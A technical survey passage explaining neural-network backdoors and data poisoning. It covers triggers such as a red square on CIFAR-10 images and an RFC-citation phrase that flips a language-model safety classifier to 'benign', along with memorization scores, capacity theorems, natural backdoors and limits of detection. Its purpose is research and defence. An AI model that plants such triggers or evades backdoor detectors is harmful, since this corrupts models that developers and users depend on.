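# Backdoors in neural networks: memorized exceptions or learned trigger rules

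## Poisoning, triggers and memorization

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden response that an attacker plants during training. The network behaves normally on ordinary inputs but misbehaves when an input contains a particular pattern. One of the simplest examples uses CIFAR-10, a dataset of 50,000 small training photographs, each labelled with one of ten classes such as airplane, frog or truck. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) put a small red square on 500 randomly chosen images (1% of the dataset) and relabelled them all as class "0", airplane. If the attack works, a classifier trained on the altered dataset still labels an ordinary photograph of a horse "horse", but labels it "airplane" if someone pastes the red square onto it.

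The 500 images are drawn at random from ten classes of equal size, so about 50 of them show airplanes. The other 450 or so show frogs, trucks, horses and the rest, mislabeled as airplanes. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) observe in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* that only the trigger connects images like these to their label. A network can fit them in two ways. It can treat each one as an exception, in effect storing that this frog and that truck count as airplanes. Or it can learn that the red square they share means airplane. Either way, the network outputs the attacker's label on the 500 training images. The outputs differ only on inputs outside the training set, or when someone changes the training set and trains again.

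### Poisoning with and without a trigger

Data poisoning means changing or adding training examples so that the trained model misbehaves in a chosen way. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, reserves the term for attackers who control part of the training data, and uses "model poisoning" for those who tamper with the model directly. The attacker may overwrite existing examples, as in the red-square case, or only add new ones. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, added examples to the training set of a language model that sorts prompts into malicious and benign. Lelle copied some of the malicious training prompts, put the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" (a citation in the style of an internet standards document) in front of each, and labeled the copies "benign".

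The red square and the RFC citation are both triggers. A trigger is the pattern, word, style or situation that activates the backdoor when it appears in an input. It can be a physical object. Goldblum and colleagues describe a yellow sticker that makes a classifier label a stop sign as a speed limit sign, and a pair of glasses that changes the identity a face recognition system assigns. For language models, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) lists single fixed tokens, sentence templates, writing styles and statistical patterns spread over many words. A trigger backdoor is poisoning meant to make any input carrying the trigger produce the attacker's chosen output. The trigger needs to work on any input because the attacker usually does not know in advance which photographs will need misclassifying.

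Attackers usually mislabel the poisoned images, but they do not have to. In a clean-label attack, they add the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class, so every label stays correct. *Checkerboard* (2026) describes this as harder because the trigger has to compete with the image's real content. A network can classify an airplane with a square on it from the airplane alone. A clean-label poison is therefore not an exception in the way a frog labelled "airplane" is.

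Targeted instance poisoning uses no trigger. The attacker alters the training data to change the model's output on one or a few particular inputs, such as a single photograph of one truck, and does not need any other truck to change class. Goldblum and colleagues categorize this as a training-only attack because the attacker never touches the input at test time, whereas a backdoor attacker must be able to add the trigger then. The attack is easy if the attacker also controls the labels. NIST notes that inserting several mislabeled examples is enough for the model to learn the wrong label, which is why most research on targeted poisoning studies attackers who cannot set labels.

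### Attack success and poison count

Researchers judge a trigger backdoor mainly by its attack success rate, the share of held-out triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's output. "Held-out" means that the model did not train on those inputs. The tester takes a set of test images, drops the ones that already belong to the target class, adds the trigger to the rest and counts how many come out as the target. In the notation of Feng, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Lilith*, slightly simplified:

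ASR = P[f(T(x)) = t], for x drawn from clean test inputs outside class t

Here f is the trained model, T is the operation that adds the trigger, and t is the target class. The attack success rate excludes images of the target class because a classifier with no backdoor labels most airplanes "airplane" with or without a red square. CIFAR-10 has 9,000 test images that don't show airplanes. If a classifier labeled 8,550 of them "airplane" after the square was added, its attack success rate would be 95%.

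Attack success rate means little by itself. Kaneko points out that a model which gives the attacker's output on every input has a perfect attack success rate, though it has not learned to tell triggered inputs from others. So testers also report clean accuracy, which *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) defines as the model's performance on unmodified samples. Khaddaj and colleagues give the attacker two corresponding aims. Effectiveness means that adding the trigger should produce the attacker's label, and imperceptibility means that performance on clean inputs should stay about where it would have been without the poison.

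The size of an attack can be reported as a poison count, which is the number of poisoned training examples, or as a share of the training set. In the red-square case, the count is 500 and the share is 1%. Either figure is enough for small datasets, but the same count can be a very different share of the training text for different language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the same 250 poisoned documents make up 0.0035% of the training text for a model with 600 million parameters and 0.00016% for one with 13 billion. A study of memorization needs the count as well as the percentage, because storing five exceptions is different from storing five thousand.

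### The memorization score

In everyday speech, to memorize something is to keep a copy of it. The standard definition for classifiers is narrower and does not require the model to be able to reproduce the image. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, proposed it as part of an argument that learning well from data with a long tail, meaning many rare kinds of example that each appear only a few times, requires some memorization. The definition compares models trained with an example to models trained without it. For example i, with input x_i and label y_i, in a training set S:

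mem(i) = P[h(x_i) = y_i | trained on S] − P[h(x_i) = y_i | trained on S without i]

Here, h is the trained model. The formula uses probabilities because training is partly random. For example, the network starts from random weights, so repeated runs on the same data produce slightly different models. Each term is the proportion of those models that give x_i its training label.

A training set might include a photograph of a frog, with no red square, that is mislabelled "airplane". If 95% of models trained with this photograph label it "airplane", and only 10% of models trained without it do, its memorization score is 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85. Models give it that label almost entirely because they trained on it. Feldman suggests counting a label as memorized when its score passes some fixed threshold, such as 0.5, so this label would count.

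A clear picture of an airliner against a blue sky might score only 0.01, because perhaps 99% of models get it right after training on it and 98% get it right without training on it. The models fit this picture even better than the frog, but they learned to do so from thousands of other airplane pictures, so leaving this one out makes almost no difference. A low score can also mean that the model never learned the label. If only 10% of models called the frog an airplane even after training on it, its score would be zero. The score can therefore be interpreted only alongside the first term of the formula, which shows whether the model fits the example at all.

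The frog is an extreme case of a common pattern. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) estimated memorization scores from models trained on random subsets of the data. They found that the high-scoring images were a mix of atypical, outlying and mislabelled examples.

The memorization score is one measure of self-influence, the effect of a training example on the model's own prediction for that example. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) compares it with cross-influence, which is calculated by the same subtraction but for the prediction on a different example. If training on a doctored frog image makes the model more likely to call a new horse with a red square "airplane", the frog image has cross-influence on the horse image. An example can have high self-influence and high cross-influence, which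 is one reason to be wary of treating memorization and generalization as opposites. *SoK* (Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis, 2023), a survey of work on memorization, calls that opposition somewhat artificial because nobody can mark the point where general patterns end and the storage of training data begins.

Backdoors also complicate the use of the memorization score, which is computed by removing one example at a time. Removing one of the 500 red-square images leaves 499 in place, and whatever the model learns from those about the missing one counts as learning from the rest of the data. Measuring the poison's total effect requires removing all 500 images together and training again. The effect of removing a set of training examples at once is called group influence, and it can be large even if no single example in the set has a high memorization score.

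### Three kinds of transfer

Testing whether the backdoor generalizes is the obvious way to find out whether the network has stored exceptions or learned a rule. There are three kinds of generalization to test, because the input that carries the trigger, the trigger itself and the behaviour that follows can each change between training and use.

A trigger transfers to new inputs if it works on inputs that were not poisoned in training. After training on 500 poisoned images with the red square, the network also labels a new photograph of a horse "airplane" when the square is added. Without this transfer, the backdoor would be useless to the attacker, because the network would mislabel only those 500 images.

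A backdoor transfers to new triggers when altered or related triggers that were never trained also activate it. An orange square might work in place of the red one, or a citation of some other RFC might get a malicious prompt past Lelle's classifier. The 500 doctored images alone don't determine which new triggers will work, because "red square", "red patch of any shape" and "small block of a single colour" all describe them correctly, and a network could have learned any of these.

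The difference between a new input and a new trigger depends on what the attacker meant to teach. If the trigger is a writing style, a fresh sentence in that style is a new input carrying the old trigger, even if it shares no words with the poisoned examples. Kaneko describes a backdoor with a function V, the verifier, where V(x) = 1 for every input that is supposed to set off the backdoor and V(x) = 0 for every other input. A backdoor transfers to new inputs when it fires on unseen inputs for which V(x) = 1. It transfers to new triggers when it fires on inputs for which V(x) = 0 because they contain something related to the trigger.

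A trigger transfers to new behaviours when it produces conduct that no poisoned example showed. The red-square classifier can hardly do this, because it can only choose among ten labels and the poison involved one of them. A language model can produce many more behaviours. Suppose the poisoned examples pair a trigger phrase only with insecure computer code, and the trained model then also gives dangerous medical advice whenever the phrase appears. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of behaviour. It uses the term in its title for conduct that is more egregious than anything in the training data and appears only when the prompt shares features with that data.

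Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. For example, a network could respond to the exact red square on every photograph anyone tries and ignore the orange square completely. It would then have learned a rule that applies across photographs, but something much closer to a memory of the trigger itself.

A high attack success rate bears only on transfer to new inputs. The test images are new, but the trigger is the one from training, and the tester counts only the output that the attacker chose. Feng and colleagues object to the usual practice on this ground. High success with the trained trigger may reflect memorization of that trigger, they argue, and does not show whether the behaviour would survive a change to it. They therefore measure a second success rate, with a family of triggers that were absent from training, and define the trigger generalization gap as the shortfall:

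gap = max(0, ASR with the trained trigger − ASR with unseen triggers)

If the red square succeeded on 98% of test images and squares of other colours on 30%, the gap would be 0.68. Souly and colleagues instead measure near-trigger accuracy, the share of inputs containing a similar but distinct trigger on which the model behaves normally. The two measures suit different attackers, because whether a narrow or a wide backdoor is more successful depends on the attacker's goal. Souly and colleagues assume an attacker who wants a precise backdoor that similar phrases do not set off. The attacker in *Lilith* wants a backdoor that still works after a defender has identified the original trigger and filtered it out.

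New behaviours are harder to measure because the tester doesn't know in advance which output to count. Dubiński and colleagues ask their models open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, with and without cues from the training data, and compare how often the answers are misaligned.

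## The view that a backdoor is a memorized exception

Neural networks fit many training examples whose labels they could not have predicted from the rest of the data. Feldman notes that training accuracy typically reaches 95–100% even on datasets where test accuracy is often between 50% and 80%. The same training methods also exceed 90% training accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, when the labels are completely random. No rule connects random labels to the pictures, so the network must have memorized them. On this view, a backdoor needs no separate explanation, because the network memorizes the poisoned examples in the same way as other exceptions.

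### Why accurate classifiers store rare examples

Textbook theory treats this kind of storage as a fault. In that theory, training should balance fit against complexity, and fitting a lone mislabelled picture adds complexity without helping on new pictures, so a well-tuned learner should not fit it. Feldman argues that such a learner would lose accuracy on most natural data. He treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations, a few common and a great many rare. Pictures of birds, for instance, vary by species and by whether the bird appears close up, in foliage or against the sky. Feldman also assumes that a classifier may do badly on a subpopulation until it has trained on at least one member.

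In a training set of n examples, many subpopulations will have exactly one member, a singleton. If the subpopulation has a frequency of around 1/n, storing the singleton's label lowers the error rate by around 1/n, because the model then gets the subpopulation's other members right. If the subpopulation is far rarer, storing the label gains practically nothing. A learner can't distinguish these two cases from a single example.

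In one of Feldman's examples, the training set has 50,000 points. Half of the data comes from 25,000 subpopulations, each with a frequency of 1 in 50,000. The other half comes from 1.25 billion subpopulations, each with a frequency of 1 in 2.5 billion. A random training set of this size will contain about 9,200 singletons from the first group and 25,000 from the second. Only those from the first group, about a quarter of the total, are worth storing, but a learner can't tell from the data which ones they are. Storing a useless label does no harm here, so the best policy is to store the label of every singleton.

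Feldman turns this into a lower bound on the error of any learning algorithm. Slightly simplified, it is:

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of singletons the classifier gets wrong)

The factor τ₁ is the average frequency of a subpopulation, given that it appeared exactly once in the training set:

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)]

Here α is the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation. The term α(1 − α)^(n−1) is proportional to the probability that the subpopulation appears exactly once in n draws, and the extra α in the numerator makes τ₁ the average frequency over those cases. Feldman computes τ₁ for a Zipf distribution, in which the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples, τ₁ is about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the examples are singletons. A ten-class classifier that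 doesn't fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the lowest achievable rate of about 15%. The size of this increase depends on the shape of the distribution's tail. If no subpopulation has a frequency near 1/n, ignoring the singletons barely raises the error rate, however many there are.

The same reasoning applies to some wrong labels. A singleton's label may be wrong, but the learner does best to fit it as long as it is more likely to be correct than any other label. If a mislabelled example comes from a well-populated subpopulation, the learner can infer the correct label from the other members, so memorizing the wrong one is unnecessary and can be harmful.

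Feldman and Zhang used their estimated memorization scores to test the theory. About 32% of the ImageNet training examples scored 0.3 or more. Removing these lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, whereas removing the same number of random examples lowered it by about 2.6. The memorized examples therefore contributed more to test accuracy than random ones, even though some were outliers or had the wrong label.

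Feldman and Zhang also looked for individual training examples that help with individual test examples. They searched for pairs from the same class in which the training example had a memorization score of at least 0.25 and raised the model's accuracy on the test example by at least 15 percentage points. In CIFAR-100, a hundred-class counterpart of CIFAR-10, they found 1,015 such pairs, involving 888 test images. Removing the training examples in these pairs cut accuracy on those 888 images from 72% to 45%, which accounted for nearly all of the fall in overall accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. For 774 of the 888 images, only one training example had an influence of at least 15 points. The strongest pairs were mostly near-duplicates, but most of the 1,015 pairs were only similar-looking pictures.

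### Why poisoned examples resemble the tail

By Feldman's reasoning, an accurate classifier has no need to memorize a frog photograph labelled "airplane" when the training set also contains thousands of correctly labelled frogs. But if the photograph has a red square added, no clean training image contains one, and the network treats the square as setting an image apart, then the photograph belongs to a subpopulation for which the attacker's label is the only evidence. Feldman's subpopulations can be as artificial as "pictures with a red square", because they depend on the representation that the learning algorithm uses and need not match human categories.

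This would explain why training fits the poison instead of leaving it misclassified, since an algorithm tuned to fit the tail will also fit whatever resembles it. It would also make the poison hard to screen out without losing useful data. A defender who discarded every ImageNet example with a memorization score of 0.3 or more would lose a third of the dataset and 3.4 points of accuracy. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue that existing frameworks conflate atypical but valid examples with noisy ones, and they want future methods to keep the valid examples and suppress the noise. Poison doesn't fit neatly into either group, because its labels are wrong, as with noise, but the model will meet more inputs of the same kind later, as with a valid rare subpopulation.

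In *Investigating LLM Memorization*, Acharya, Lin and Jha call backdoor attacks "a form of shortcut memorization". They use the same measure of memorization, based on mutual information, to detect backdoors in language models and to extract training data from them.

The resemblance is weaker in frequency and reach. The 500 red-square images make up 1% of CIFAR-10, which is 500 times the frequency at which singletons are worth storing. With 499 others like it, no single image needs a high memorization score. Leave-one-out scores of real poisoned examples can test this directly. The memorized examples that Feldman and Zhang found mostly helped with one or two similar pictures, whereas a working trigger changes the label of almost any photograph. The long-tail theory gives a good reason why a network would fit the poisoned images, but it doesn't show that the network stores them one by one.

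### Memorization capacity

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, give a version of the view in which the learner memorizes a whole region of unusual inputs rather than single examples. They consider problems with two labels, +1 and −1. A function h* gives every input its true label and belongs to a class of functions H. The learner uses empirical risk minimization, meaning it picks a function from H with the fewest errors on the training set.

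The trigger is a patch function, which turns one input into another, for example by adding an invisible character to an email. Manoj and Blum require that a patch leave the true label unchanged, so spam with the extra character is still spam. A patch is fully consistent if h*(patch(x)) = h*(x) for every input x, where h* gives the true label, but their main results need this to hold only with probability 1 on clean data. If h* is a linear classifier, adding a fixed vector parallel to its boundary is a consistent patch. So is adding any vector shorter than the margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest clean point.

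The attacker chooses a target label t, a patch and a number m. The attacker then draws m random examples whose true label is not t, patches them, labels them t and adds them to the training set. The attack success rate is the share of new patched inputs with a true label other than t that the learner's function labels t. The attack succeeds if some function in H fits both the clean and the poisoned examples without error and if, with high probability, the attack success rate is at least 1 − ε however many clean examples there are. With enough clean data, the learner's function will also be accurate on clean inputs.

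Whether such an attack exists depends on the memorization capacity of the problem. Manoj and Blum say that H can memorize k irrelevant sets on top of h* if there are k separate, non-empty sets of inputs X₁, …, X_k with the following property. For every way of assigning labels b₁, …, b_k to the sets, some function ĥ in H satisfies:

ĥ(x) = b_i for every x in X_i, and P[ĥ(x) = h*(x)] = 1 for clean inputs x

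The memorization capacity is the largest such k. The sets are irrelevant, meaning that clean data has zero probability of landing in them. If clean data could land in a set, at least one choice of label for that set would make ĥ disagree with h*. The capacity is at most the VC dimension of H, which is the largest number of points that functions in H can label in every possible way.

For a backdoor, the relevant sets are those an attacker can reach by patching every input whose true label is not t. Manoj and Blum prove that a successful attack exists if the capacity for such sets is at least one. Some function in H then agrees with h* on clean data and gives label t to the whole patched set, so it makes no training errors. The learner must therefore also choose a function that makes no training errors, though it may be a different one. By standard learning theory, a function that fits enough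 random clean examples will be right on most new clean inputs, and one that fits enough random poisoned examples will give label t to most new patched inputs. Up to a constant factor, (VC dimension + log(1/δ))/ε poisoned examples are enough, where δ is the permitted probability of failure. A capacity of k allows k attacks at once, each with its own trigger.

Manoj and Blum also prove the converse, that no attack can succeed if the capacity is zero. Suppose an attack did succeed. Clean inputs must have zero probability of falling in the patched set, because otherwise labelling that set t would cause errors on clean data. The function h* gives the set its true label, while the backdoored function gives it label t and agrees with h* on clean data. The set can therefore take either label without changing the labels of clean data, so the capacity is at least one, which contradicts the assumption.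 The proof assumes an attack that works however small the permitted errors are, so it doesn't rule out a cruder backdoor that slightly lowers clean accuracy.

The number of poisoned examples in the first theorem doesn't depend on the number of clean ones, so the poisoned share can be as small as the attacker likes. This holds because the learner fits every example, including the exceptions. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, point out that capacity results don't give the trade-off between the poisoned share and the strength of the trigger. They study a learner that minimizes average squared error and may fit a few examples poorly. For a linear model trained this way, cutting the poisoned share by a factor of 100 requires a trigger ten times stronger. If the model can also learn a feature that detects the trigger, the trigger needs to be only about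 three times stronger.

Linear classifiers with more dimensions than the data needs are easy to backdoor. Manoj and Blum show that if clean data lies in an s-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space, the capacity is at least d − s. The attacker doesn't need to know which subspace the data occupies, because a random direction works as a trigger with probability at least 1 − δ if the true classifier has margin γ and d is at least some constant times s·log(s/δ)/γ². A random vector of length 1 then almost certainly has a component shorter than γ within the data's subspace, so adding it doesn't change the true label. Most of its length lies outside that subspace, where the learner can assign any label.

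The capacity can also be zero. Suppose clean data fills a disc except for the true boundary, a line through the centre, and the learner can choose only straight boundaries through the centre. Turning the boundary by even one degree mislabels two thin wedges of the disc, or 1/180 of the clean data if the points are evenly spread. Every other classifier the learner could choose also mislabels some clean data, so an attacker cannot plant a backdoor without causing errors on clean data.

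Some learners remain vulnerable even when clean data fills the space. Manoj and Blum also consider clean data spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1. The true label switches s times along the interval, and the learner may use functions that switch up to d times. Two spare switches are enough to give one isolated point the wrong label, so the capacity is at least (d − s)/2, rounded down. Each memorized set here is a single point, the closest case in the theory to a literal exception.

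### A two-dimensional example

Two coordinates are enough to work through the linear case. Clean positive examples are points (a, 0) and clean negative examples are points (−a, 0), where a is between 1 and 2. The true label is the sign of the first coordinate. The trigger adds (0, 3), which leaves the true label unchanged. The attacker adds the trigger to some negatives, producing points (−a, 3), and labels them positive.

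A linear classifier with weights w = (w₁, w₂) outputs the sign of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. With w = (1, 1), it gives:

- clean positives a value of a, which is positive;
- clean negatives a value of −a, which is negative;
- triggered negatives a value of 3 − a, which is at least 1 and therefore positive.

The classifier makes no mistakes on the training set and misclassifies every triggered negative, including those outside the training set. The excess capacity is the weight w₂, which clean data doesn't constrain because its second coordinate is always zero. The weights (1, −1) would fit the clean data equally well and label triggered negatives correctly.

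Suppose the attacker adds only one poisoned example, (−2, 3). Any classifier of this form that fits the clean data has a positive w₁, and fitting the poisoned point also requires 3w₂ > 2w₁. The classifier then gives any triggered negative a value of 3w₂ − a·w₁, which is greater than (2 − a)w₁ and therefore positive. A classifier that fits this single exception must therefore misclassify every other triggered negative.

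This example also shows the main objection to calling the result memorization. The weights (1, 1) don't record any particular poisoned example. They implement a rule that a high second coordinate counts towards the positive label, and the rule applies to inputs the classifier has never seen. Manoj and Blum's definition of memorization covers such rules. To memorize a set, a function must give the same label to every point in it, so an isolated point on the interval and an unlimited set of triggered inputs each count as one memorized set. Their attacker also succeeds only if the trigger works on new inputs. Their theorems therefore can't show that a backdoor is a memory rather than a rule, because they count transfer to new inputs as memorization, when that transfer would suggest a rule.

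Manoj and Blum acknowledge that their notion of memorization differs from Feldman's, which concerns examples that the learner needs for the problem itself. Theirs concerns excess capacity "on top of the learning problem at hand". Manoj (2025), in *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science*, describes this capacity as the extent to which a learner can memorize irrelevant, arbitrarily labeled data from outside the clean distribution. The theorems establish that a backdoor needs capacity that the clean task leaves free, but not whether the network uses that capacity to store examples or to learn a rule.

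### How stored points can transfer

Defenders of the exception view can reply that transfer to new inputs doesn't prove that the learner has a rule. A nearest-neighbour classifier stores the training set and gives each new input the label of the closest stored example. In the two-dimensional example, suppose it stores the clean data and one poisoned point, (−1, 3), with a positive label. An unseen triggered negative at (−1.5, 3) is 0.5 away from the poisoned point and at least 3 away from every clean one, so the classifier labels it positive. The same happens to every other triggered negative, since the furthest, at (−2, 3), is 1 away from the poisoned point. The attack success rate is therefore 100%, although the backdoor consists of one stored example.

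Feldman relies on the same effect. Under the nearest-neighbour rule, one stored example sets the label for its whole subpopulation if the members are closer to one another than to anything else. Feldman proves a similar result for linear classifiers in high dimensions when subpopulations point in nearly independent directions, and expects deep networks to behave similarly. Storing an example helps accuracy only if it affects the predictions for others.

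But this reply depends on the size of the trigger. Suppose the trigger adds only (0, 0.2), so the poisoned point is at (−1, 0.2), and the clean examples are packed closely along the line. An unseen triggered negative at (−1.5, 0.2) is 0.5 away from the poisoned point but only about 0.2 from the clean negative directly below it, so the classifier labels it correctly. The stored exception works only for triggered negatives with a below about 1.2, a fifth of the range. The attacker could cover the whole range with three poisoned points, at a = 1.2, 1.6 and 2. But if the data varied in many directions, the attacker would need far more, because the poisoned points would have to cover all the combinations of values in those directions.

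A linear classifier can still make the small trigger work on every input. With weights (1, 11), it gives triggered negatives a value of 2.2 − a, which is always positive, and it still fits all of the clean data. But its boundary now passes within 0.09 of the nearest clean point, whereas before the attack it could have stayed 1 away. Manoj and Blum prove that, given enough clean and poisoned data, a linear learner required to keep the full clean margin can't fit the poison if the trigger's length is at most that margin. Its failure to fit the training set would reveal the attack.

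The red square covers only a few of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image, while two different photographs usually differ at almost every pixel. If distance is measured in pixels, the stored image closest to a new horse with a red square would therefore usually be a clean one, and the square would have little effect on a nearest-neighbour classifier. For stored examples to explain the backdoor, the network must use a different measure of distance, one that places a horse with a square close to a frog with a square. Learning such a measure is hard to distinguish from learning the trigger as a feature.

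Networks change the distances between their internal representations of examples when they memorize. Feldman and Zhang trained a network on all of CIFAR-100, froze everything except its last layer, and retrained that layer on random subsets of the data. Only 38 training examples then had memorization scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained whole networks. They conclude that most memorization happens before the last layer, so the network has already placed memorized examples near others of their class by the time they reach it. A network could move a doctored frog image among the airplanes in the same way. Whether a new horse image with a red square would also move there depends on which features of the frog image the network used.

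*Backdoor Smoothing* (2020) provides evidence against the idea that poisoned examples are small, isolated regions of wrong labels. It adds random noise to an input many times and measures how much the predicted class varies. If a triggered input were in such a region, a little noise should often change the prediction back to the true class. Instead, the study finds that backdoors make the network's decisions smoother around triggered inputs. This fits the linear classifier above, but it also fits the nearest-neighbour classifier with the large trigger, whose single stored point determines the predicted class over a wide area.

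*Few-shot Backdoor Attacks via Neural Tangent Kernels* (Hayase and Oh, 2022) compares how training points influence predictions under two kernels. With a Laplace kernel, nearby points have more influence, and as the kernel narrows the predictor becomes a nearest-neighbour rule, which Hayase and Oh consider naturally robust to backdoors made from a few poisoned examples. With the neural tangent kernel, which approximates very wide networks, they conjecture that more distant points have more influence. In a toy problem, a backdoor designed for the Laplace kernel changed the prediction for only one triggered test point, while the neural tangent kernel was more vulnerable. If real networks resemble the neural tangent kernel, a few poisoned examples can affect inputs that are nothing like them, which would not happen in a nearest-neighbour memory.

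## The view that a trigger is a learned feature

Many defences against backdoors treat the poisoned examples as outliers. They borrow from robust statistics, where most of the data comes from a known distribution, an adversary chooses the rest, and an algorithm looks for the points that don't fit. This requires some knowledge of how the good data is distributed, and nobody has a formal description of the distribution of photographs. Khaddaj and colleagues therefore propose treating the trigger, a red square, as one more feature of the images, like a blue sky or a pair of ears. The 500 poisoned images are the ones that contain it.

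The term is older than their paper. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) uses the term "backdoor features" and includes some that the attacker doesn't have to add to a picture, such as a rare car colour.

### Hats, tennis balls and antlers

Khaddaj and colleagues pasted generated images of hats onto varying numbers of cat pictures in ImageNet to show that a backdoor can look like an ordinary feature. They left the labels unchanged, so the cats in hats were still correctly labelled. Models trained on this dataset were more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared in a picture from another class. This is a clean-label backdoor, but the same dataset could have come from people who like to photograph cats in hats. It is hard to say why a detector should flag the pictures in one case and not the other.

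An attacker may not have to change the training data. ImageNet has a "tennis ball" class, and adding a small tennis ball to a picture of something else can make an ordinary classifier predict that class. In CIFAR-10, adding antlers to other animals makes models more likely to predict "deer". These are weaker examples than the hat, because a picture with a tennis ball pasted into it does contain a tennis ball, and antlers are part of a deer. Hats have no such connection to cats, or red squares to airplanes.

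Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, looked for natural backdoors more systematically. They downloaded 56 unpoisoned models and searched each for a fixed transformation that would make the model assign many inputs to a chosen class without changing how a person would label them. They found 315 such backdoors. In one ImageNet model, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture caused 94% of the validation images to be classified as the target class. In a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, inserting the word "tomatoes" could flip the classification of 90% of the test reviews.

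Tao and colleagues trace these weaknesses mainly to the datasets. They built triggers that worked on three CIFAR-10 models and tested them on models with different architectures. Most still succeeded more than 70% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. This suggests that different networks learn the same trigger-like patterns from the same clean data, which supports the feature view.

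These results give the view only limited support. Tao and colleagues found their triggers by optimization, with full access to a trained model, and a search over pixels can find a pattern that no training image contained. Some triggers were also very large. The composite type replaces half of the picture with half of another image, so its average success rate of 99.95% is unsurprising. Triggers that slightly warp the image, which attackers can plant by poisoning, had almost no natural counterpart and succeeded only 31.5% of the time on average.

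Natural and planted triggers also seem to work differently inside a network. Tao and colleagues tested the defence fine-pruning, which was designed for planted backdoors and removes neurons that are mostly inactive on clean inputs. It barely affected natural backdoors. They attribute this to natural backdoors relying on features the model needs for its normal task.

*EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) uses a difference of this kind to distinguish natural triggers from planted ones. In one clean ImageNet model, a small patch resembling the eye and beak of a junco made the model label 78% of hummingbird pictures "junco". The method finds the smallest set of internal features that separates hummingbirds from juncos, then the smallest set that separates plain hummingbirds from hummingbirds with the patch. If the two sets largely overlap, the trigger is probably natural. Added to an existing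 scanner, the method removed 78–100% of its false alarms on clean models, while the number of planted backdoors it missed rose by 0–30%. The method needs clean samples of every class, and it assumes that a planted trigger uses features other than those that distinguish the classes.

### Why detection needs an assumption

Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that detecting poisoned examples is an ill-defined task unless the defender assumes something about the data or the attack. They sort existing defences by what they assume, and point out where each assumption can fail:

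- Some defences assume that poisoned and clean examples form separate groups in the network's internal representations. An attacker who knows this can design poison that blends in.
- Some assume that the trigger is small or has a particular shape, which a hat need not.
- Some assume that training on the poison does not help the model with clean examples. Clean-label poison can help.
- Some assume that a model can do well using only features found in more training examples than the attacker can alter. Khaddaj and colleagues cite Feldman's long-tail argument against this, because many useful features appear in only a few examples.

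*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) proves a formal version of the claim. Clean examples come from a distribution P₀ and poisoned ones from P_b. The detector receives the entire training set and the exact distribution P₀, and must decide whether the set contains poisoned examples. It must work for every pair of distributions whose total variation distance is at least 1 − β. This distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never produce the same example.

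If β is above zero and there are infinitely many possible examples, every detector does no better than chance on at least one pair. With finitely many possible examples, a reliable detector can exist only if the training set is large enough. For images the size of CIFAR-10's, with β = 0.001 and a permitted error of 10%, the training set would need at least 10^3697 examples.

The obstacle disappears when β = 0, meaning that clean data never contains anything the attacker adds. A defender who knew that no clean photograph contained a red square could look for red squares. Manoj and Blum make a similar assumption when they require the sets a learner memorizes to have zero probability under clean data. The theorem therefore applies to cases like the hat, where poisoned and clean examples can overlap. It also covers only detection that must succeed against every possible attack, and Pichler and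 colleagues stress that detectors can still work in particular settings.

*Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation* (2023) describes one such setting. Like Khaddaj and colleagues, it treats a backdoor as a correlation between a simple feature and a label. But in its text datasets, triggers were much more strongly correlated with their target labels than harmless features were with labels, so filtering by correlation strength gave near-perfect protection against attacks that insert words. The filter relies on the trigger's correlation being unusually strong, which an attacker could try to avoid.

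*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) shows that backdoors can also be detectable if the trigger is drawn at random. The attacker may alter the model directly, but must make it misbehave on the trigger while changing its output on at most a share ε of all inputs. The defender receives a model and one input and must decide whether that input is the trigger. If the attacker could choose the trigger, the original and backdoored functions would be interchangeable, so no defender could tell them apart. With a random trigger, a defender with unlimited computing power can succeed almost always if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. The defender repeatedly predicts the input's label from small samples of the model's behaviour on other inputs, takes a majority vote, and rejects the input if the model's answer disagrees.

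More recent detectors still depend on assumptions of this kind. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a detector that examines a model's weights. It flagged every backdoor in the study, but two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate also scored 5–6% above its threshold, which had been set on the assumption of a single training recipe. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026) points out that attackers face a similar difficulty, because no finite set of checks can establish that a backdoor is undetectable.

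### Measuring the strength of a feature

The assumption that Khaddaj and colleagues prefer is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define this in four steps.

A feature is a function φ that takes an input and returns 1 or 0. For the red square, φ(x) = 1 if the picture x contains the square and 0 otherwise.

The support of a feature is the set of training examples that have it:

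Φ(S) = {(x, y) in S : φ(x) = 1}

In the red-square dataset, the support is the 500 doctored images.

The output function g(k) describes how well models do on examples with the feature when exactly k of their training examples have it:
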